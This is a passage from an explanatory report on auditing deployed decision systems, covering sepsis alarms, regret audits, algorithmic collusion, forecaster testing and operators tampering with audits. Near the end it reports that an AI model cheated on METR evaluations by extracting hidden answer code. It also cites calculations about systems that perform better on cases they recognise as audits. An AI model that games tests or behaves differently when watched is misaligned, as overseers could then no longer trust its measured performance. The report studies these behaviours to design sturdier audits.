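COMPAS seems to have remained in use despite these findings. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, a review from November 2025, describes it as a tool in current use.

### A sepsis alarm and its successor

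Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make a patient's organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers then tested the sepsis model on their own patients and got very uneven results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across these tests. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One likely reason for the weak results is that the model counted antibiotics as a warning sign, although a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already.

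*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first Epic model as a regression with the same fixed weights everywhere. That is fairly simple, so the model is a poor example of a complex system losing to a simple one. An AUC alone also doesn't measure regret, because every rule will do badly at a hospital where sepsis is hard to predict.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared it with the first version across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version sent the alarms while the old one calculated scores in the background without sending any. This arrangement suits an audit because both versions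 score the same patients at the same time and nobody can adjust the benchmark afterwards.

Wong and colleagues found that the new, more complex version outperformed the old one at all four sites and at every alarm setting. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When each version's alarm was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the new version's alarms were correct, compared with 7 to 14 percent of the old version's.

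Yet even the new version would be less accurate than a rule of never raising the alarm. At the Michigan hospital, 4.1 percent of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis, so that rule would be right 95.9 percent of the time. The new version caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases and raised no alarm in 83 percent of the other visits, so it was right about 82 percent of the time. Over 1,000 visits, it would catch about 25 cases and raise about 163 false alarms. It is better than never raising the alarm if one early warning is worth more than six or seven false alarms, a tradeoff most hospitals would probably accept. At the site where the old version did worst, it raised about 13 false alarms for each case it caught.

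The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Only the new version was trained on local records, so some of its lead may come from that rather than from its more complex method. The analysis also left out patients who had sepsis in the first hour but no blood count yet, and these made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The new version's alarms could also affect its measured performance. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alarm more likely to be counted as correct. The old version's scores were silent, so they had no such effect. An alarm may also lead to early treatment that prevents organ failure, in which case a correct alarm is counted as false. Sepsis rates stayed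 close to their earlier level at all four sites, which suggests that neither effect was large.

The comparison also didn't include a very simple rule, such as a count of abnormal vital signs. The study therefore shows that the new version beat its predecessor, but not by how much it beats what a nurse could work out at the bedside. The result still matters to many operators because, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

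### A warning system with no record of the help it led to

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used more than 40 facts about each student in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the student's risk of dropping out, and gave schools the resulting scores. The department maintains that the scores can lead to help that keeps students in school. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department never told schools how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did.

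As in the earlier example of a dropout warning system, the outcome that matters is graduation, not accurate prediction. To compare the scores with a rule like "help the students who miss the most lessons", an auditor would therefore need to know which students received help. The data cover eleven years of scores across a whole state but don't include this information, so they can't support the comparison.

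### Which of these would pass as audits

These studies differ in how close they come to an audit of a deployed system.

| Comparison | Result for the system | Benchmark fixed beforehand? | Outcomes observed? | In real use? | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends and last week's figure | Lost | No, but it has nothing to adjust | Yes | Yes | About 440 weeks, in eight winters |
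| Cell models and addition | Lost | Unclear, but it has nothing to adjust | Yes | No | 62 pairs at a time, from one experiment |
| Cell models and the average result | Tied | No, the researchers added it while revising the paper | Yes | No | 24 to 210 genes per dataset |
| COMPAS and two facts | Tied | Unclear | Only if police or courts noticed | Yes | 7,214 defendants |
| Epic's new version and its old one | Won | Yes | Mostly, but alarms can affect them | Yes | 227,091 visits, 7,401 with sepsis |
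| Wisconsin's scores and any rule for giving help | Unknown | No benchmark | Not the help | Yes | Eleven years of students |

The Epic study comes closest, but its benchmark was a previous version rather than a simple rule. Google Flu Trends is the best example of a deployed system that lost to a simple rule. Its 440 weeks aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than 440 independent observations would, but the rule led in all ten regions, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

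Choosing a benchmark late matters less when the benchmark has no settings. Nobody can tune "the same as last week" to fit the log, though somebody could still try twenty such rules and report the best. The marketing study that Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe had a better safeguard, because its rule was already in use. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months was gone. Researchers kept the nine-month cutoff and compared the rule with a standard statistical model. The rule was wrong about 23 percent of the airline's customers, compared with 27 percent for the model, and about 17 percent of the clothing firm's, compared with 25 percent. The rule and the model tied for an online music shop. The researchers had fitted the model for the test, so this was not an audit of a deployed system either.

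Nearly all the systems in the table make predictions, which are the easiest case because they usually come with full feedback. Less evidence exists for systems that set prices or pay claims, where feedback is partial. The marketing-budget audit is an exception, but most of what it compared was estimated.

These results also can't be used to estimate how often AI systems lose to simple rules. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a survey of 97 comparisons of forecasting methods in which the complex methods had 27 percent more error on average. But they openly advocate simple rules, and published cases may be skewed because a simple rule that beats an expensive system makes a better paper than one that loses to it. The cases give an operator reason to make the comparison, but it has to use its own log to find out whether its system or the simple rule performs better.

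## Passing the audit while still falling short

A system can pass a regret audit with a complete and truthful log and still cause avoidable losses. The regret threshold allows some loss, and a counterpart who understands how the system learns can take money from it without causing any external regret. An auditor who doesn't know the system's true costs may also mistake a poor decision for a good one.

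### Losses below the threshold

With a regret threshold of $2 per decision, a system that makes a million decisions a year can lose $2 million every year and still pass. The pricing audit passes sellers whose regret is up to double the target, minus a margin of error that shrinks as the log grows. A seller with a very long log can therefore keep its regret just below double the target indefinitely and still pass.

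Regret also measures only the payoff that the system gave up, and other people may lose far more. In the earlier example of two colluding sellers, the first seller gives up about 0.006 per buyer. The value that buyers get minus the price they pay averages 0.191 under competition and 0.121 under collusion, so collusion costs each buyer an average of 0.070, more than ten times the seller's regret. The seller would still pass an audit with a threshold of 0.01, even though that threshold is less than 6 percent of what the seller earns. A regulator should therefore work out how much harm to buyers a threshold would allow before setting it.

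Because regret is an average, a system can pass the audit even if all its permitted errors fall in a few important cases. Suppose an insurer's system decides 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are for $100,000 each and the rest for $1,000 each. If each correct decision scores 1, a system that gets every large claim wrong has a regret of only 0.01 against a rule that gets them right and does equally well on the rest, even though the large claims make up about half the money. Scoring in dollars would give the large claims more weight, but mishandling 1,000 small claims would then affect only about half a percent of the total. A separate threshold for each important group addresses both problems, if the groups contain enough cases.

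External regret leaves even more room for a system to pass the audit while falling short, because good results can offset bad ones, as they did for the document system. Good results in one period can also offset bad results in another, which a clever opponent can exploit.

### Free at first, expensive later

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller whose buyer uses a learning algorithm. In the paper's example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. The best single price earns the seller 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

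The buyer's algorithm is *mean-based*, which means it nearly always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. Many standard algorithms with low external regret work this way. The buyer can bid 1 and get the item, or bid 0 and get nothing. The seller charges nothing for the first 600 rounds and 1 for the last 600.

The algorithm keeps a separate running total for each value and bids 1 while that total is positive. The total for a value of 1/2 reaches 300 in the free rounds, then falls by 1/2 per round and reaches zero only at the end. The total for a value of 1/4 reaches 150 and falls to zero at round 800. The buyer therefore pays 1 in every round from 601 to 800 and in about half of the remaining 400 rounds, so the seller collects about 400 instead of 300.

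With a more elaborate menu of bids, the seller can collect almost the item's full value to the buyer, which is 600 here. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several buyers. The seller can gain even if the buyer never bids above its value. Braverman and colleagues give an example with falling prices in which the seller collects 350.

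An audit of the whole log against constant bids would find nothing wrong. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer's total is zero, the same as if it had never bid. Swap regret is also zero, because the buyer made the same bid in every such round and replacing them all with another bid would gain nothing. The buyer should have acted as if the item were worth only 1/4 and stopped bidding at round 800. Braverman and colleagues built an algorithm that also has low regret against this kind of pretence, and proved that no seller can earn noticeably more from it than by charging the best fixed price.

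An auditor can add such rules to the benchmark class or examine the second half of the log separately. In those rounds, the buyer loses 1/2 each time it pays 1 for an item worth 1/2. Some of that loss is excusable because nobody could tell at round 601 whether the new price would last, but that uncertainty doesn't justify overpaying for 600 rounds.

### When swap regret exposes the trick

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies the same problem in general two-player games. In the following example from the paper, each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

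| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. A mean-based learner soon settles on Left, which earns it slightly more than zero. After the switch, Left's total quickly drops below zero. Middle is now the best reply, but its total starts at −500 and rises by 1 per round, so it reaches zero just as the game ends. The learner therefore plays Right, whose total is always zero, and the opponent earns about 1,000.

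No constant action would have earned the learner more than about zero, so its external regret is close to zero. But playing Middle every time it played Right would have gained the learner about 500, so its swap regret is about 0.5 per round.

If the opponent had instead announced one fixed mixture of moves and let the learner choose its best reply, the most it could have earned is zero. Economists call this maximum the opponent's *Stackelberg value*. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that an opponent facing a learner with vanishing swap regret can earn no more than this value, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) adds that low swap regret is necessary for this limit to hold in every game, because an opponent can do substantially better in some game against any learner without it. When players have private information,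 as in the auction, the comparison has to be more refined than a swap between actions, according to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026).

For a system with only two actions, such as paying or investigating a claim, checking external regret is nearly as good as checking swap regret. Replacing every "investigate" with "pay" is the same as always paying, and the reverse swap is the same as always investigating. If neither constant rule would have gained more than 0.01 per decision, swap regret is at most 0.02.

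### Two sellers with no external regret

In these examples, the learner loses, so its operator has a reason to fix it. By contrast, Hartline and colleagues (2025) constructed a market in which both sellers gain and neither has any external regret in the long run. The colluding seller discussed earlier passed such an audit because it had private information about buyers. In this market, neither seller has private information, and demand never changes.

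The sellers have no costs and effectively choose between prices of 1, 2 and 3. Every buyer buys from one of them. If both charge 2, neither can gain by changing its price, and they earn 1.23 and 0.77 per round. Neither seller earns more in any correlated equilibrium.

Seller 1 instead charges 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 3 for 1,100 rounds, while seller 2 uses a mean-based algorithm. In the first phase, seller 2 earns the most by charging 1. Charging 3 earns almost as much, and charging 2 earns 0.085 less per round than charging 3. Once seller 1 moves to 3, seller 2's best reply is 2, which earns 1.23 per round against 1.155 for charging 3. But by then 2 is 85 behind 3 in total profit. At a gain of 0.075 per round, it would need about 1,133 rounds to catch up, and until then the algorithm charges 3.

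The table shows each seller's total payoff, holding the other seller's actual prices fixed in the first four rows and ignoring the short delay before seller 2 reacts.

| Prices charged | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual prices (1, then 3) | 2,645 | 1,656 |
| Always 1 | 1,574 | 1,260 |
| Always 2 | 2,640 | 1,653 |
| Always 3 | 2,645 | 1,656 |
| Both sellers always charge 2 | 2,583 | 1,617 |

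Neither seller could have earned more with a constant price, and both earn more than they would by competing. But seller 1 would have earned more by charging 2 whenever it charged 1, and seller 2 by charging 2 whenever it charged 3. Their swap regrets are about 0.074 and 0.039 per round, respectively.

If neither seller had swap regret, their prices would form a correlated equilibrium, and neither could earn more than it does when both charge 2. Requiring low swap regret from both sellers therefore rules out this outcome in any long log, up to the regulator's tolerance.

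The example is weaker as evidence of likely harm. Buyers pay 2.05 on average instead of 2, because the cheap rounds nearly make up for the expensive ones. The second phase must also be between about 1.07 and 1.13 times as long as the first, or one of the sellers will have external regret or seller 2 will switch to 2. The example proves that external regret is the wrong standard for this purpose, but not that real sellers could often exploit the gap.

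### Why one honest learner is not enough

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this, because it reports near-monopoly prices in markets where one seller has no swap regret. In its main model, the cheaper seller gets every sale, there are no costs and no buyer will pay more than 1. If prices move in steps of 0.01, competition drives them to 0.02 or less.

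Suppose one seller uses a learning algorithm with low swap regret, and its rival charges 1.00 in a random half of rounds and 0.49 in the others. The learner's best reply is 0.99, which wins half of the sales and earns 0.495 per round. Charging 0.48 would undercut the rival every time but earn only 0.48. The rival sells in the other half of rounds and earns 0.245 per round. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, even though the rival never reacts to the learner's prices and so can't be threatening it.

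The learner would pass an audit that its rival would fail. With the learner's price at 0.99, the rival could have earned 0.98 per round by always charging 0.98, so its regret is 0.735. Hartline and colleagues make this point in reply, and it reconciles the two results because low swap regret guarantees competitive prices only if every seller has it. A regulator who passes one seller without auditing the others has therefore learned little about what buyers pay.

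The rival's strategy may still make business sense, because if the rival always charged 0.98, the learner would soon charge 0.97. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that some pairings of a learner with low swap regret and a fixed mixture of prices are stable, meaning that neither seller would gain by switching algorithms. Sellers in such a market have no reason to correct the problem themselves. However, in the same model, prices become competitive when both sellers use mean-based algorithms with low external regret, so the high prices come from the combination of strategies and not the learner alone.

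### Costs that the auditor doesn't know

All these calculations assume the auditor knows the payoff. The pricing audit instead uses the lowest regret across all the seller costs the regulator considers possible, so a collusive price can look like the honest choice of a seller with higher costs.

Hartline and colleagues showed in their 2025 simulation that this can happen without anyone lying. The two sellers from the earlier pricing example used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score for each price and normally picks the highest-scoring one. Each algorithm used its seller's true cost. In most of 100 runs, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 and earned 0.169 and 0.122 per round, compared with 0.159 and 0.114 at competitive prices.

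The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With the example threshold of 0.006, a regulator who considered 0.3 possible would have passed this seller. At a higher cost, the seller loses less profit on each sale that goes to the rival, so a high price looks more reasonable. If the rival charged 0.65, a price of 0.60 would be most profitable for a seller whose cost was about 0.26.

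A longer log doesn't help, because the seller's behaviour fits the higher cost. The regulator can instead narrow the range by investigating what production costs in that market. Hartline and colleagues also suggest that companies that supply pricing software could be required to log the costs that sellers enter. The regulator mainly needs a convincing upper limit on the cost. Estimated regret is a convex function of the assumed cost (its graph never bends downwards), so if the range lies entirely below the best-fitting cost, the lowest regret is at the top of the range. The two estimates above imply that regret falls to 0.006 at a cost of about 0.23 or lower, so a limit of 0.25 would be too high to catch this seller.

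The same problem arises wherever the operator can choose how to weigh different mistakes. Suppose a fraud detector flags 1,000 payments and 50 of them are fraudulent. If one missed fraud is as bad as 20 false alarms, flagging them all is better than flagging none. If it is only as bad as 10, flagging none is better. An auditor who accepts any weight from 5 to 50 therefore lets the operator choose one at which the detector beats a policy of flagging nothing, whatever its mistakes cost. The auditor should instead estimate the weight from records of fraud losses and staff time.

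### Forecasters who know nothing

Testing forecasters by their calibration, as the statistician Philip Dawid proposed, has a more basic weakness. Someone who knows the true probabilities will pass his test, as *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) recounts. But Foster and Vohra showed that randomised forecasts can be calibrated against any sequence of events, so someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass.

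Their proof connects calibration with regret. The forecaster picks from a short list of probabilities, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent, and treats each one as an action scored by its squared error. Suppose she said 30 percent on 100 days and it rained on 50 of them. Her average squared error on those days is 0.29, and saying 50 percent would have reduced it to 0.25. The gain of 0.04 is the square of the gap between her forecast of 0.3 and the actual frequency of 0.5. Low swap regret therefore means that, apart from rounding, this gap is small for every probability she uses often. To keep swap regret low, she needs only a suitable algorithm, a record of past rain and a way to randomise.

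In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that the problem extends beyond calibration. If a test has a fixed length and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes it at least 95 percent of the time, a forecaster who doesn't know them can do as well. The argument uses a game in which an opponent chooses the probabilities and the forecaster tries to pass. If she knew how the opponent chose, she could report the correct probabilities and pass at least 95 percent of the time. The minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, then implies that she has a random strategy that does as well without knowing. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests without a fixed length, provided that a decision to fail her on some day doesn't depend on her predictions for later days.

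Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found a way around the problem in 2006. The forecaster must state at the start what she would predict after every possible history. They proved that there is a test that the true theory passes with certainty, while a forecaster who is only pretending to know it will fail on some sequences of weather, however she randomises. But the guarantee concerns endless sequences, so it has little practical use.

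Comparing two forecasters is more practical. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed choosing the one who gave the higher probability to what happened. Suppose the true chance of rain is 90 percent on half of all days and 10 percent on the rest. A forecaster who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, but after 20 days, a rival who knows each day's true chance will typically have given the observed sequence of weather a probability about 1,500 times as high.

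Feinberg and Colin Stewart instead check calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. If it rains on 90 percent of the days when one forecaster says 90 percent and the other says 50, the second forecaster fails. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) reports their result that an informed forecaster always passes this test, while an ignorant one tested alongside her can pass only in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. There is no such guarantee if both are ignorant. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) explores replacing the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes and seeing whether the forecaster accepts it.

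### What a regret audit still proves

These theorems weaken a regret audit much less, because the audit measures the payoff itself. If a system passes by running a no-regret algorithm over the benchmark rules, it has earned about as much as the best of them. An operator who wanted that payoff got it, whether or not the system uses any knowledge of its task. The benchmark also serves as the rival forecaster. Someone who forecasts a 50 percent chance of rain every day will pass a calibration test in a place where it rains half the time, but will have high regret if a benchmark rule predicts rain better.

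The theorems do undermine conclusions about what the system has learned. Suppose a lender's model corrects its default probabilities after every batch of results and stays well calibrated for years. This doesn't show that the model has learned what makes borrowers default, so the lender has little reason to trust it on a new kind of loan whose results will take three years to arrive. A better test is to freeze the model and score it on later cases, because this removes the feedback that an algorithm could use to stay calibrated without having learned anything about borrowers.

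A well-informed system can also pass a calibration test while it withholds information that users need. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an expert may earn more from untruthful forecasts that still pass. Suppose a company forecasts rain and rents out umbrellas in the town where each day has either a 90 or a 10 percent chance of rain. Getting wet is a loss of 1 to a customer, renting an umbrella costs 0.5, and customers rent one whenever the forecast is at least 50 percent. If the company forecasts 50 percent every day, it stays calibrated and rents out umbrellas every day instead of every other day. On the drier days, customers pay 0.5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. If a barometer distinguishes the two kinds of day, an auditor who compares the customers' losses with those under the rule "rent when the barometer is low" will find a regret of 0.2 per day.

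## Tampering with the audit

Avoidable losses can go unnoticed even when the log is truthful, and an operator can also interfere with what the auditor sees. It can show her a different system from the one it deployed, leave out records, behave well only when an audit is due, or influence how outcomes are scored. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and kept pollution low only during them, so the results were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road.

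### Switching models after the audit

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, worked out what an auditor needs to guard against a later switch of models. Their auditor sends cases to a company's model and sees only its answers. She wants to estimate the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a yes, a measure called demographic parity. After the audit, the company can deploy any model that gives the same answers to the cases she sent, because she could send those again. Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if every model the company could switch to has a gap close to her estimate.

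An audit can be accurate and still leave the company room to change the result afterward. Suppose the model accepts nobody in one group, and the other group has 200 members. The auditor checks 100 of them at random and finds that the model accepts 50, so 50 percent is a good estimate for the whole group. But the company can then accept or refuse all of the other 100, which would make the group's acceptance rate as high as 75 percent or as low as 25 percent. If the model can produce any combination of answers, the auditor must check at least 90 percent of the group to guarantee an error of at most 5 points.

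An auditor needs far fewer checks if she knows the model is simple. If it accepts everyone above a certain income, ten well-chosen questions are enough to work out its answers for 1,000 applicants, because each question halves the range in which the cut-off can lie. Yan and Zhang found the best fixed procedure for choosing questions for any known type of model. But they also proved that even estimating how many questions this procedure needs is computationally intractable, so they designed a faster method that needs somewhat more questions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* still used their code for comparison in September 2026, except on a dataset with more than two groups, which the code can't handle.

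This advantage disappears for very flexible models. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model can fit any set of answers, no method of choosing cases protects against a switch better than random sampling, because the answer in one case gives no information about the others. They also tested common models for data in tables and found that more flexible ones left more room for manipulation. They hope these results will persuade lawmakers to let regulators do more than send a model questions.

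### How much room a limited audit leaves

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company can always widen the gap between two groups after an audit of limited size. If the auditor checks $B$ cases and the larger group has $s_{\max}$ members, then

$$\text{possible increase in the gap} \;\ge\; \frac{N - B}{s_{\max}},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers the company could change to widen the gap. These are the refusals in the favoured group and the acceptances in the other.

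Suppose each group has 1,000 members, and the model accepts 600 from one and 400 from the other. The gap is 20 points and $N$ is 400 + 400 = 800. If the auditor checks 200 of those 800 cases, the company can still widen the gap by 60 points, to 80. A random sample of 200 from all 2,000 members would include only about 80 of the 800 cases, so the company could widen the gap by about 72 points. To prevent any widening, the auditor would have to check all 800.

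Verma and colleagues also considered an auditor whose sample must contain equal numbers from both groups and show the size of the gap to within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the company in the example can widen the gap by 67.5 points. (Their measure ignores which group is ahead, so the sample may show the gap in the wrong direction. If the direction has to be right too, the figure is 71.5.)

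The formula assumes that the company's model can produce any set of answers. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression or small neural network that would still match the audit, the increase in bias was always smaller than the formula gives. On the COMPAS data, a logistic regression could add very little bias once the auditor had checked about 50 cases. The formula therefore overstates the increase for simple models, but it may be more accurate for large networks.

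The same counting argument applies to regret. Suppose a benchmark is right in 75 percent of 10,000 cases and the system in 80 percent, and the auditor checks a random 1,000. The operator could then switch to a system that is right only in the 800 or so checked cases that the old one got right. Regret over all 10,000 cases would rise from −0.05 to about 0.67.

A company may profit from an unfair model, but hardly any operator profits from a system that is nearly always wrong. A switch is more likely when the operator's interests differ from the payoff the auditor measures, such as when a seller gains from collusion or a firm wants to run a cheaper model.

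An audit of live decisions avoids the problem for past decisions, because the audited system made them. A later switch can't change that result, but it makes the result a poor guide to future decisions. This kind of audit also depends on the log, which the operator usually keeps.

### Leaving out records

An operator can hide a regret of 0.05 by leaving out only 5 percent of the log. Suppose that in 10,000 cases, the benchmark alone was right 1,250 times and the system alone 750 times. If the operator deletes 500 of the 1,250, the two appear equally good. The auditor can guard against this by having every case numbered on arrival and comparing the total with a count that the operator can't easily alter, such as the number of payments through its bank.

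With partial feedback, the operator could instead misstate the action probabilities. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 70 successes at an action probability of 0.1 gave an estimated success rate of 0.7. If the operator records a probability of 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.35. An auditor can catch this because a system with those probabilities should have chosen the action about 200 times, not 100. Subtler misstatements are harder to detect unless the operator has committed to its random numbers beforehand, so that the auditor can repeat each draw.

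Operators can also skew the selection of test cases before the audit begins. deVadoss considers audits that draw test cases from a mix the operator declares to be typical. In 500 simulated deployments, operators tilted the declared mix towards easy cases. Among deployments that failed too often to deserve a certificate, this raised the average chance of getting one from 0.2 to 45.7 percent. A large enough fine, based on how far the declared mix was from the real one, brought the chance back to about 0.2 percent.

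No finite fine produces complete honesty, because for a very small distortion, the better chance of passing outweighs the added fine. The regulator must also be able to see the real mix, for example in the logs of the cloud platform that hosts the system.

An operator can tamper with an audit by leaving out records, even if the remaining ones are a fair sample. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated an operator that reports a performance score and the number of records it is based on every six months for six years. In the rounds she checks, the auditor learns the true score and objects if the reported score differs from it by more than 1.96 standard errors.

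An operator that overstated its score by 5 points from 1,000 records failed the first check, because the auditor's tolerance was about 3 points. With 100 records, the tolerance was more than 9 points, and the same overstatement went undetected for all six years. Auditing more often did not help. Requiring at least 500 records exposed the operator at the first check, but it would also penalise an honest operator with few cases.

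The trick works because this auditor resolves uncertainty in the operator's favor. The pricing audit instead adds its margin of error to the estimated regret, so submitting fewer rounds makes it harder for a seller to pass.

### Behaving well on audit days

Burnat and Davidson also simulated an operator that reports honestly in rounds when it expects a check and overstates its score by 5 points in all others. When the operator knew the check dates, none of their five auditing policies ever caught it. One of these policies switches to checking every round after a suspicious result, but the operator's honest reports in checked rounds never triggered the switch.

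When the auditor instead drew four of the 12 rounds at random and kept them secret, she caught the operator in all 30 simulated runs. An operator that always overstated lasted 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed which four rounds to report honestly lasted 2.1. The second could have escaped only by guessing all four correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

These simulations show how fast an auditor would notice, but not whether operators would be deterred, because Burnat and Davidson included no profits or penalties. The simulation settings also aren't based on the behaviour of real firms.

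In a regret audit, an operator that knows the audit period in advance could run its most expensive model during that period and a cheaper one for the rest of the year. If the log covers the whole year, the auditor can prevent this by choosing the audit periods at random after all the decisions have been made.

### Deciding what counts as success

Whoever defines the outcome can often choose a favourable definition. An operator might count a complaint as resolved when the customer stops writing, when an employee closes the file or when a survey response is positive. Burnat and Davidson simulated an operator with five such estimates of the same score, each with a typical error of 4 points. The operator always reported the highest and so overstated its score by about 4.5 points, although each estimate was unbiased. An auditor who checked every third round took 2.7 rounds on average to catch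 the operator, or 4.2 after correcting for repeated tests.

The system may influence the outcome measure without any instruction from the operator. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, found this problem in June when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It defined cheating as trying to improve the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

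The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. The table compares METR's results with an invented regret audit of 1,000 tasks, in which the system solves 600 honestly, cheats on 150 and fails the rest. The benchmark policy solves 700, including 60 of the 150 on which the system cheats.

| Cheating counts as | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% range | Regret in the invented audit |
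|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.10 |
| Nothing (attempts left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 0.05 |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | −0.05 |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

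It is easier to decide how to score cheating in a regret audit because the audit measures what the system achieved, not what it could have done. A solution that only satisfies the scoring program is worth nothing to the operator and should count as a failure. The auditor should adopt this rule before seeing the results. Even with the rule, cheating that nobody detects will still count as success.

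### How often to check

Random checks deter tampering only if they are frequent enough or the penalty is high enough. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this for people who claim benefits or credit. An authority announces how likely it is to check each kind of claim, and people then claim whatever pays them most. If several patterns of claims are possible, the paper assumes the one that is worst for the authority.

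In their example, half the people qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Anyone caught falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. If the authority checks a share $p$ of the higher claims, a false claim earns $2 - 4p$ on average and an honest one earns 1, so lying is more profitable when $p$ is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4, the two earn the same, and in the worst case everyone who qualifies for 1 claims 2. Each check costs the authority 1, and it gains nothing from serving someone who lied. Its average result per person is then 0.25. With slightly more checking, everyone is honest and the result jumps to almost 1.875.

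To deter lying, the chance of a check must exceed the gain from lying divided by the penalty. Suppose an operator saves $50,000 in every month that it secretly runs a cheaper model, and the fine is $400,000. The auditor then has to check more than one month in eight, assuming that a check always reveals the switch and that the operator pays the fine. If checks reveal only half of all switches, she has to check more than one month in four. The operator can know these probabilities, as long as it doesn't know which months she has chosen at random.

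A fixed audit budget also has to cover the worst case. In the example with 1,000 people, all of them might claim the higher payment, so the authority needs a budget for more than 250 checks. Once people know it has this budget, only 500 claim the higher payment, and the authority carries out about 125 checks. With a budget for 250 checks or fewer, universal lying remains possible whatever the authority's policy.

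### Commitments and sealed samples

An operator can make later changes to its logs detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash of each day's log before anyone knows the outcomes. The hash is a short code computed from the log, and it no longer matches if anyone alters a record afterwards. This doesn't help if the operator falsified or omitted records before computing the hash.

deVadoss proposes a similar code for the deployed system, covering the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. Any change would invalidate the certificate. The platform that hosts the system should do the checking, since an operator that checks itself could ignore a change.

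The auditor can commit herself too. In deVadoss's *sealed audit*, she draws a random sample of future live cases and publishes a code that fixes the list without revealing it. The system then handles all its cases as usual. Afterwards, someone judges the outcomes of the sampled cases, and the auditor reveals the list. The system can't treat sampled cases differently because it can't recognise them, and the auditor can't replace cases whose outcomes she dislikes.

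deVadoss calculated how much this matters for a system that fails in 6 percent of cases when the limit is 5 percent. It receives a certificate if it fails at most 11 of 400 audited cases. In the calculation, the system fails 60 percent less often in any case that it recognises as part of an audit.

| Type of audit | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|
| Separate test cases, system recognises all of them | 74.3% |
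| Separate test cases, system recognises half of them | 8.7% |
| Sealed sample of live cases | 0.2% |

An auditor could measure regret by running the benchmark policy on the same sealed cases and scoring both its decisions and the system's. Because the cases come from live use, she doesn't have to rely on the operator's description of a typical mix of cases.

The sealed audit is hard to run because the people who judge the outcomes must be independent of the operator, who could otherwise corrupt the results after the list is revealed. They must also leave no trace that the system could detect while it is still deciding, such as an unusual request for a customer's file. deVadoss tested the idea only in calculations and simulations, and suggests trying it next on a real software agent whose results a program can check.

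### Outside data and inside auditors

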